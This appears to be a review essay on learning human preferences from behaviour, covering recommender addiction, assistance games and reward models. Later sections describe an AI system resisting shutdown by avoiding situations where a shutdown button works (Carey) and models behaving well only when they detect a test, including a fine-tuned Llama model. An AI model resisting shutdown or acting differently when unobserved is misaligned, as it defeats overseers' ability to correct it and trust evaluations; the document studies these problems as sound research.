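In the simulated world, a short session has a 50 percent chance of turning into a long one, and long sessions can have harmful after-effects. One half of the recommender earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other half earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. In the final design, both halves learn from every interaction. The baseline was a recommender in which both halves pursued engagement.

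The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender pursued only engagement, the majority of users who found most content highly addictive ended up repeatedly choosing short-term rewards over what was best for them. An early version of the new design reduced this addiction-like behaviour, but many users eventually left. The final version reduced the behaviour substantially for all types of user, and more of them settled into a balance of short sessions and healthy activities. According to the paper, it did so without sacrificing engagement.

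Livella and colleagues set β themselves, so the recommender never had to infer it. They could also classify a user as addicted because they knew from the simulator which behaviour was best for that user in the long run. A real platform doesn't have that information. If it penalised all long sessions, it would drive away keen viewers as well as addicted ones. The researchers list synthetic data, simplified users and the lack of social interaction among the study's limitations. They also report that addiction persisted under challenging conditions.

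### Can one model of choice stand for everyone?

Agarwal and colleagues let users differ in what they find useful, but assume that impulse fades faster than utility for everyone. Anwar and colleagues let the weights differ between users, but assume that everyone combines enrichment and temptation in the same way. *From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) tests whether a single choice rule can represent a varied population.

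One study simulated two years of film choices, month by month, for 2,461 MovieLens users. It tested each of five recommenders with 14 rules for how users choose films, such as taking the top two recommendations, picking two at random or favouring films near the top of the list. It then compared the mix of genres in each user's simulated history with the mix in their real one.

Of the 14 rules, the one that most often came closest favoured the top of the list very strongly. It was the best rule for only 19 to 26 percent of users, depending on the recommender, and the worst for 4 to 6 percent. Ungruh and colleagues conclude that one rule can't capture a diverse group of users.

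They are probably right, but these figures are weaker evidence than they look. If all 14 rules were equally good, each would come out best for about 7 percent of users by chance. One of the recommenders also listed films in random order, so rules that differed only in how they used a film's position in the list should have scored the same with it. Instead, their average similarity to real histories ranged from 0.829 to 0.864, probably because they picked different numbers of films. The simulated histories included the films each user had actually rated before the simulation began, so a rule that added few films kept them close to the real ones. The researchers acknowledge that the number of choices affects their measures.

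They also gave each user the rule that had matched that user best with one recommender, then tested this mixture of rules with the other four. The mixture beat the best single rule with three of the four, but only by 0.002 to 0.005. The gain might have been smaller still on new data, because the researchers had chosen the rules using the same two years of real viewing.

Even a perfect choice rule for every user would describe only what they watch. Ungruh and colleagues could select each person's rule by checking it against the films that person had rated. But a platform's logs contain nothing it could use to check whether someone returns out of habit or because the app is useful.

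### Asking people directly

A recommender system could ask its users what they value. Platforms already run satisfaction surveys, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that these produce far less data than clicks and viewing times. They therefore suggest using surveys to find out what kind of content a platform has, and so how far it can trust engagement as a sign of what users value. For example, a platform could ask people how many videos they had wanted to watch. If they wanted to watch two on average but watched five, the extra three imply that p is 0.75, as in the third row of the table of session lengths.

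It could also ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. For viewers like those in that row, the average net value would be 2.0 after one video, 2.2 after three, 1.7 after five and −1.5 after ten. Without impulses, the average would keep rising with session length. Such surveys could also help with the habitual gossip watcher, if that viewer is willing to admit regretting the time.

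People can also tell a recommender what they want to see. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) built a system that accepts requests in ordinary language. It estimates how well each item fits the request and combines this estimate with the usual prediction of engagement. They trained it on 220,000 simulated judgments of how well films matched requests. Language models wrote the requests and made the judgments.

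In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film rating platform, the system gave people a greater sense of control than traditional filters and made them more satisfied with their recommendations, without reducing engagement. The study is small, and satisfaction with a list of films is only a first step towards being glad to have watched them. The system can also misinterpret requests. When asked for "movies with a green ogre", it listed two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

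A larger difficulty is that people tell the system little about what they want. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use existing platform controls, such as a button for seeing less of something, and that these controls often don't work when used. They also expect people to put only a small part of their preferences into words, so the system still has to infer the rest from behaviour.

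People may not be glad to get what they ask for, either. The person who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* stated a preference for it, but leaving it unwatched for months suggested a different one. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of the rental service Quickflix by Milkman and colleagues (2009), which found a similar gap between the DVDs customers put in their queues and the order in which they watched them. Neither what customers queue nor what they watch is enough by itself to determine which preference a recommender should serve.

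The designer of a system that uses both has to decide how much weight to give the request. Platforms usually set such weights by testing different values on live users. If they keep the value that holds people's attention longest, engagement will determine how much the requests count. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users set the weight themselves.

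## What would justify a claim to have solved value alignment this way?

The methods described so far infer rewards for particular purposes, such as planning a route or recommending a film. A much bolder claim is that they could solve value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. A program would infer people's reward functions from their behaviour, and a powerful AI system would then maximise those rewards.

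Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the grid experiment with 12 kinds of simulated user, calls this *ambitious value learning*. Shah's blog post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the aim as learning a function that captures what people care about, so that a system more capable than people could do better for them than they could for themselves. Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data in order to consider the idea in its strongest form. Researchers could even put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and watch what the person does.

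A commenter objected that someone with different memories might become a different person with different values. Shah replied that researchers could start from the person as they are now and only add new experiences. But Shah added that the search for one true function is probably hopeless if different experiences give someone different values.

### What the claim needs

The claim holds only if every statement in the left-hand column is true.

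| The claim requires that | What could support this |
|---|---|
| A reward function can represent what people want | Choices that stay consistent across settings and over time, even between options that are hard to compare |
| The model of how people choose is right, or close enough | Independent evidence of their mistakes, such as what they choose after learning a fact they had missed |
| Behaviour determines the reward, apart from differences that don't affect what the system should do | A proof that covers the model and the kind of data in use |
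| The estimates are accurate | Parameter recovery with realistic users and amounts of data |
| The reward still applies in situations that the system brings about | Correct predictions of how people react to new interventions |
| The system ought to maximise this reward | A moral argument |
| The system does maximise it | Tests of the system and inspection of its internal workings |

Evidence for one of these statements often depends on assuming that others are true. For instance, a proof that behaviour determines the reward assumes that the person has a reward function and chooses in a known way.

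No behavioural data could establish that a system ought to maximise the preferences it infers. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that inverse reinforcement learning treats facts about how people behave as instructions for how an AI system should behave. Someone may enjoy humiliating their colleagues, for example, and a system that inferred this correctly would still have no good reason to help them.

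### The easy problem that is still hard

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

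Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such a table is compatible with any reward. Christiano argues that a system meant to do better than the person also needs a model of which behaviour is mistaken, so that it can leave the mistakes out. A more accurate model of someone's behaviour imitates them better, mistakes included. Checking predictions can't supply the model of mistakes, because treating a habit as a mistake and treating it as a preference can lead to the same predictions.

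Suppose a city planner always approves wide roads with few trees. An imitation of the planner will do the same. To design a better city, a system would have to determine whether the planner dislikes trees or underestimates how hot the streets will get. Christiano doubts that there is a principled way to decide such questions for people in general. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what people want an assistant to maximise.

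Another suggestion in the comments on Shah's post was to ask people how they want their lives to go, simulate lives of that kind, and learn their values only from those. Shah replied that this also assumes a model of mistakes, in which people can be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. The commenter agreed that this assumption was false in their own case. The method might still come close enough to give good results, but it relies on a judgement about which of people's statements to trust, and the table of behaviour doesn't contain that judgement.

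### Learning enough to be useful

Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Driving from one place to another is such a domain, but running a company is not. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single score can represent what they want.

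A claim to have learned enough for a task like this needs much less support. Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data, and in the simple tasks that Hong and colleagues tried, modest errors in the user model did only modest damage. Developers can also ask people whether the result suited them. But the learned reward may be useless for other tasks. For example, learning how someone weighs price against quality when buying biscuits teaches an assistant very little about how they would choose a care home for a parent.

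The harder a system searches for the best option, the more accurate its approximation has to be. Suppose all the options are equally good, but the system's estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If it picks the best-looking of three options, it will overestimate that option's value by 0.8 on average. If it picks from a million, the average overestimate will be about 4.9. A reward that is accurate enough for choosing between three routes home may therefore be a poor guide for a system that can consider every way of rebuilding the road network.

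Shah once thought that ambitious value learning was the only option. A common argument was that any superintelligent system would act as if it were maximising some utility function, and that even a slightly wrong one could lead to disaster, so people had to get it right. Shah later concluded that the first premise doesn't limit the kinds of system people can build, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. They could build systems that accept correction, follow human norms or help with particular kinds of task.

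Shah's change of mind was therefore largely about whether anyone needs a complete and exact reward function. Shah would rather build systems that start with an adequate understanding of people's preferences and keep learning while they act on it. Shah also expected the proof that any reward fits any behaviour to be a problem only in theory. But a system that learns from feedback still has to assume something about how the feedback relates to what people want.

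### Systems that keep asking

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of learning as a game between a person and a robot. Only the person knows the reward function, but both players know the prior probability of each possible reward function. The robot's reward is the reward the person gets, so the robot does better by finding out what the person wants, and the person does better by teaching it. Games like this are now called *assistance games*.

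In one example, the person makes two items of office supplies, then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to this person and a staple 0.49. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. But if the robot began by treating all preferences as equally likely, it would infer from this that they probably like paperclips much better, and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

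A person who knows that a robot is learning from them therefore has a reason to act differently than they would alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect users to violate IRL's standard assumption that people simply pursue their own reward efficiently. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a much faster way to solve these games, which also allows for people who aren't perfectly rational.

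Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that asks a question only if the answer is likely to improve its next action by enough to outweigh the burden of asking. Suppose the right action scores 10, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question that settles the matter subtracts 1. An assistant that is 80 percent sure what the user wants scores 8 on average by acting and 9 by asking, so it should ask. If it is 95 percent sure, it should act.

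On household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. The users were simulated by a language model that differed from the assistant's own user model, which makes this a harder test than one where the two match. But these users always had a definite intent to reveal, because the researchers had supplied it.

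A system that asks only when it is uncertain also has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined language models that worked with a partner to place pieces correctly. The models asked more questions when they were less certain, but hedging whenever a model's uncertainty was above its median would have caught only 57 to 68 percent of wrong placements and hedged on 41 to 48 percent of correct ones.

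### When the true reward isn't on the list

Asking questions helps a system choose between the rewards it can represent, but the true one may not be among them. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes a robot arm away because they want it to stay farther from them. The robot can't represent distance from people, but it can represent distance from the table, which the push also changed, so it wrongly infers that the arm should stay closer to the table.

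Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent this. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to two explanations, and the push had a 1 in 100 chance under the first and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the second. By Bayes' rule, the robot then assigns 91 percent probability to the first, even though the push was very unlikely under both. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) says that such methods compare hypotheses without testing whether any of them is correct.

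Their remedy is to estimate the person's rationality coefficient along with the reward. If the person looks erratic under every hypothesis, the robot takes this as a sign that its list is incomplete. This works when no hypothesis fits the behaviour but fails when a wrong one fits well, which Bobu and colleagues acknowledge becomes more likely as the robot's hypotheses become more flexible. The bus enthusiast's reward fits the swimmer's original Fridays perfectly, so the confidence of a robot that could represent only that reward would stay high.

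Much of the theory still assumes that the list of possible preferences is given. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) assumes a finite set of them, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that both players know how likely each preference is. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose possible intents in words, which is far more flexible, but the model could still leave out the right intent.

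*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which such an error makes a system ignore the person altogether. The system chooses between a cautious action and a bold one, and the person is equally likely to welcome or hate the bold one. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has put a wrong sign in the system's reward function.

| | Cautious action | Bold action, person welcomes it | Bold action, person hates it |
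|---|---|---|---|
| Real reward | 1 | 2 | −50 |
| Reward as a faulty system calculates it | 1 | 2 | 54 |

A correct system learns from the person's instructions which of the two preferences they have and acts on it. A faulty system calculates that the bold action is better whichever preference the person has, so nothing they say can change its choice, and it would gain nothing by asking a question. The disaster occurs in 5 percent of cases and causes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in all the other cases.

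Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because a faulty system expects more reward from carrying on. If programmers force the system to obey the button, the average outcome becomes positive again. But a faulty system will avoid the situations in which the button works if it can. According to Carey, earlier theorems about systems deferring to people don't apply here, because they require the system's beliefs about the reward to be correct.

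Carey invented the numbers, so they don't show how likely such errors are. But the same thing can happen with other mistakes, and checking the system's predictions might not reveal them. In another of Carey's examples, a person always takes the better of two actions. The system predicts the person's choices perfectly, but it can't tell the two actions apart and always carries out the worse one. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

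### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a system should aim to satisfy preferences, even correctly inferred ones. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and often haven't settled how to weigh one value against another.

Suppose many people can't decide between a job in music and one in medicine, and an extra £500 for the music job doesn't settle it. If the two jobs were equally good for them, any extra pay would settle it. When they have to choose, half take each job, with or without the £500. Fitting a Boltzmann model to these choices would imply that the jobs are equally good and that money is worth nothing to these people.

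Preferences also change, and an AI system may cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), by Kanwal and Tran, argues that if alignment only means satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards for its role, agreed on by the people it affects. A good assistant, for example, would help someone think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and would refuse to harm others on that person's behalf.

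One response is to repair the model of preferences instead of giving it up. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes an assistance game in which everyone has complete preferences and argues for allowing incomplete ones. In the comments on the blog post, Shah suggested that even if people contradict themselves, one could in principle rank every possible sequence of actions and find a function that makes the top one best. This shows a suitable function exists if the ranking does. But someone who can't compare two careers may have no such ranking, and even if they had one, their behaviour might not reveal it.

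A better answer is that standards for a role don't remove the need for user models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that assistants still have to learn what each user prefers. An assistant can't help a musician consider a job offer without some idea of what matters to the musician, and it could mistake a habit for a value just as a recommender system can. Their proposal makes such mistakes less dangerous but no easier to detect. An assistant that leaves the decision to the musician does less harm with a wrong estimate than a system that optimises for that estimate.

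### What a reward model assumes about raters

According to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that acting on people's preferences also means acting on their values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use raters' choices between pairs of answers to fit a *reward model* that scores each answer.

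A reward model is a user model whose users are the raters, because the usual training method assumes that raters choose by the Boltzmann formula at a temperature of 1. The method normally also assumes that all raters share the same scores and disagree only at random.

Raters often disagree for other reasons. Suppose 60 percent of them like a blunt answer best, then a gentle one, then a flattering one. The other 40 percent like the gentle answer best, then the flattering one, then the blunt one. If raters compare every pair equally often, the blunt answer wins 60 percent of its comparisons. The gentle answer wins 40 percent of its comparisons with the blunt one and all of its comparisons with the flattering one, which is 70 percent overall. The reward model will give the gentle answer the highest score, although most raters prefer the blunt one. If the flattering answer had been left out of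 the comparisons, the blunt one would have scored highest.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) that pooling raters like this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking. The gentle answer may well be a good compromise, but developers who pool ratings are using this voting rule, even if they didn't intend to.

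The scores may also not describe what the raters want for themselves, because developers often ask them which answer follows the instructions better or is less harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat the raters' choices as judgements about a standard, and as evidence of what that standard is. If most raters overlook a certain kind of abuse, the reward model will learn not to penalise it, however accurately it predicts their choices. To claim that a chatbot has learned human values, a developer would have to show what question the raters were answering and why they were the right people to ask.

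Developers can't avoid the problem by writing the reward themselves. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Alice rewards a robot for reaching a pot of gold and for keeping to dirt paths. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and the robot drives into it. The paper treats a written reward as one more piece of behaviour, which shows what the designer wanted only in the situations they had in mind.

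Other methods begin with explicit principles. In constitutional AI, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see as a step towards their proposal, a language model uses such principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and developers train it on the revisions. Nobody has to infer a complete reward function from behaviour, but people still have to choose the principles, and the model has to apply them to users whose wishes it can only partly infer.

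### Judging a system by its behaviour

Whatever target developers choose, they need evidence that the finished system pursues it. They usually test how it behaves, so they again have to infer a goal from behaviour, this time the system's instead of the user's.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that under two conditions, no finite set of behavioural tests can show which goal a system has. The system must be able to respond to clues that it is being tested, and two possible goals must produce the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these conditions, so the theorem is mainly useful for showing what someone would have to rule out before treating good test results as proof of alignment.

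In one illustration, three robots cross grids that contain lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but half of the layouts in real use have none. One robot avoids lava everywhere. Another depends on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. The third takes a risky shortcut to save steps whenever it detects few guardrails. All three behave safely in every test.

Santos-Grueiro also limits how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use:

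difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information)

The difference is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions between testing and real use, and the information is how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If those observations let the system guess correctly 60 percent of the time, no action can become more than about 20 percentage points more or less likely in real use. If the system can always tell, the formula sets no useful limit. More realistic tests therefore help, but real use also brings requests and situations that no test included, which help the system tell the two apart.

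Researchers can build such a system. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model that complied perfectly when there were explicit signs of an evaluation, but not when the same intent was only implicit. This doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. Inspecting a model's internal workings might separate systems that behave alike in tests, but researchers would first have to establish that what they find is a stable goal and not another response to being tested.
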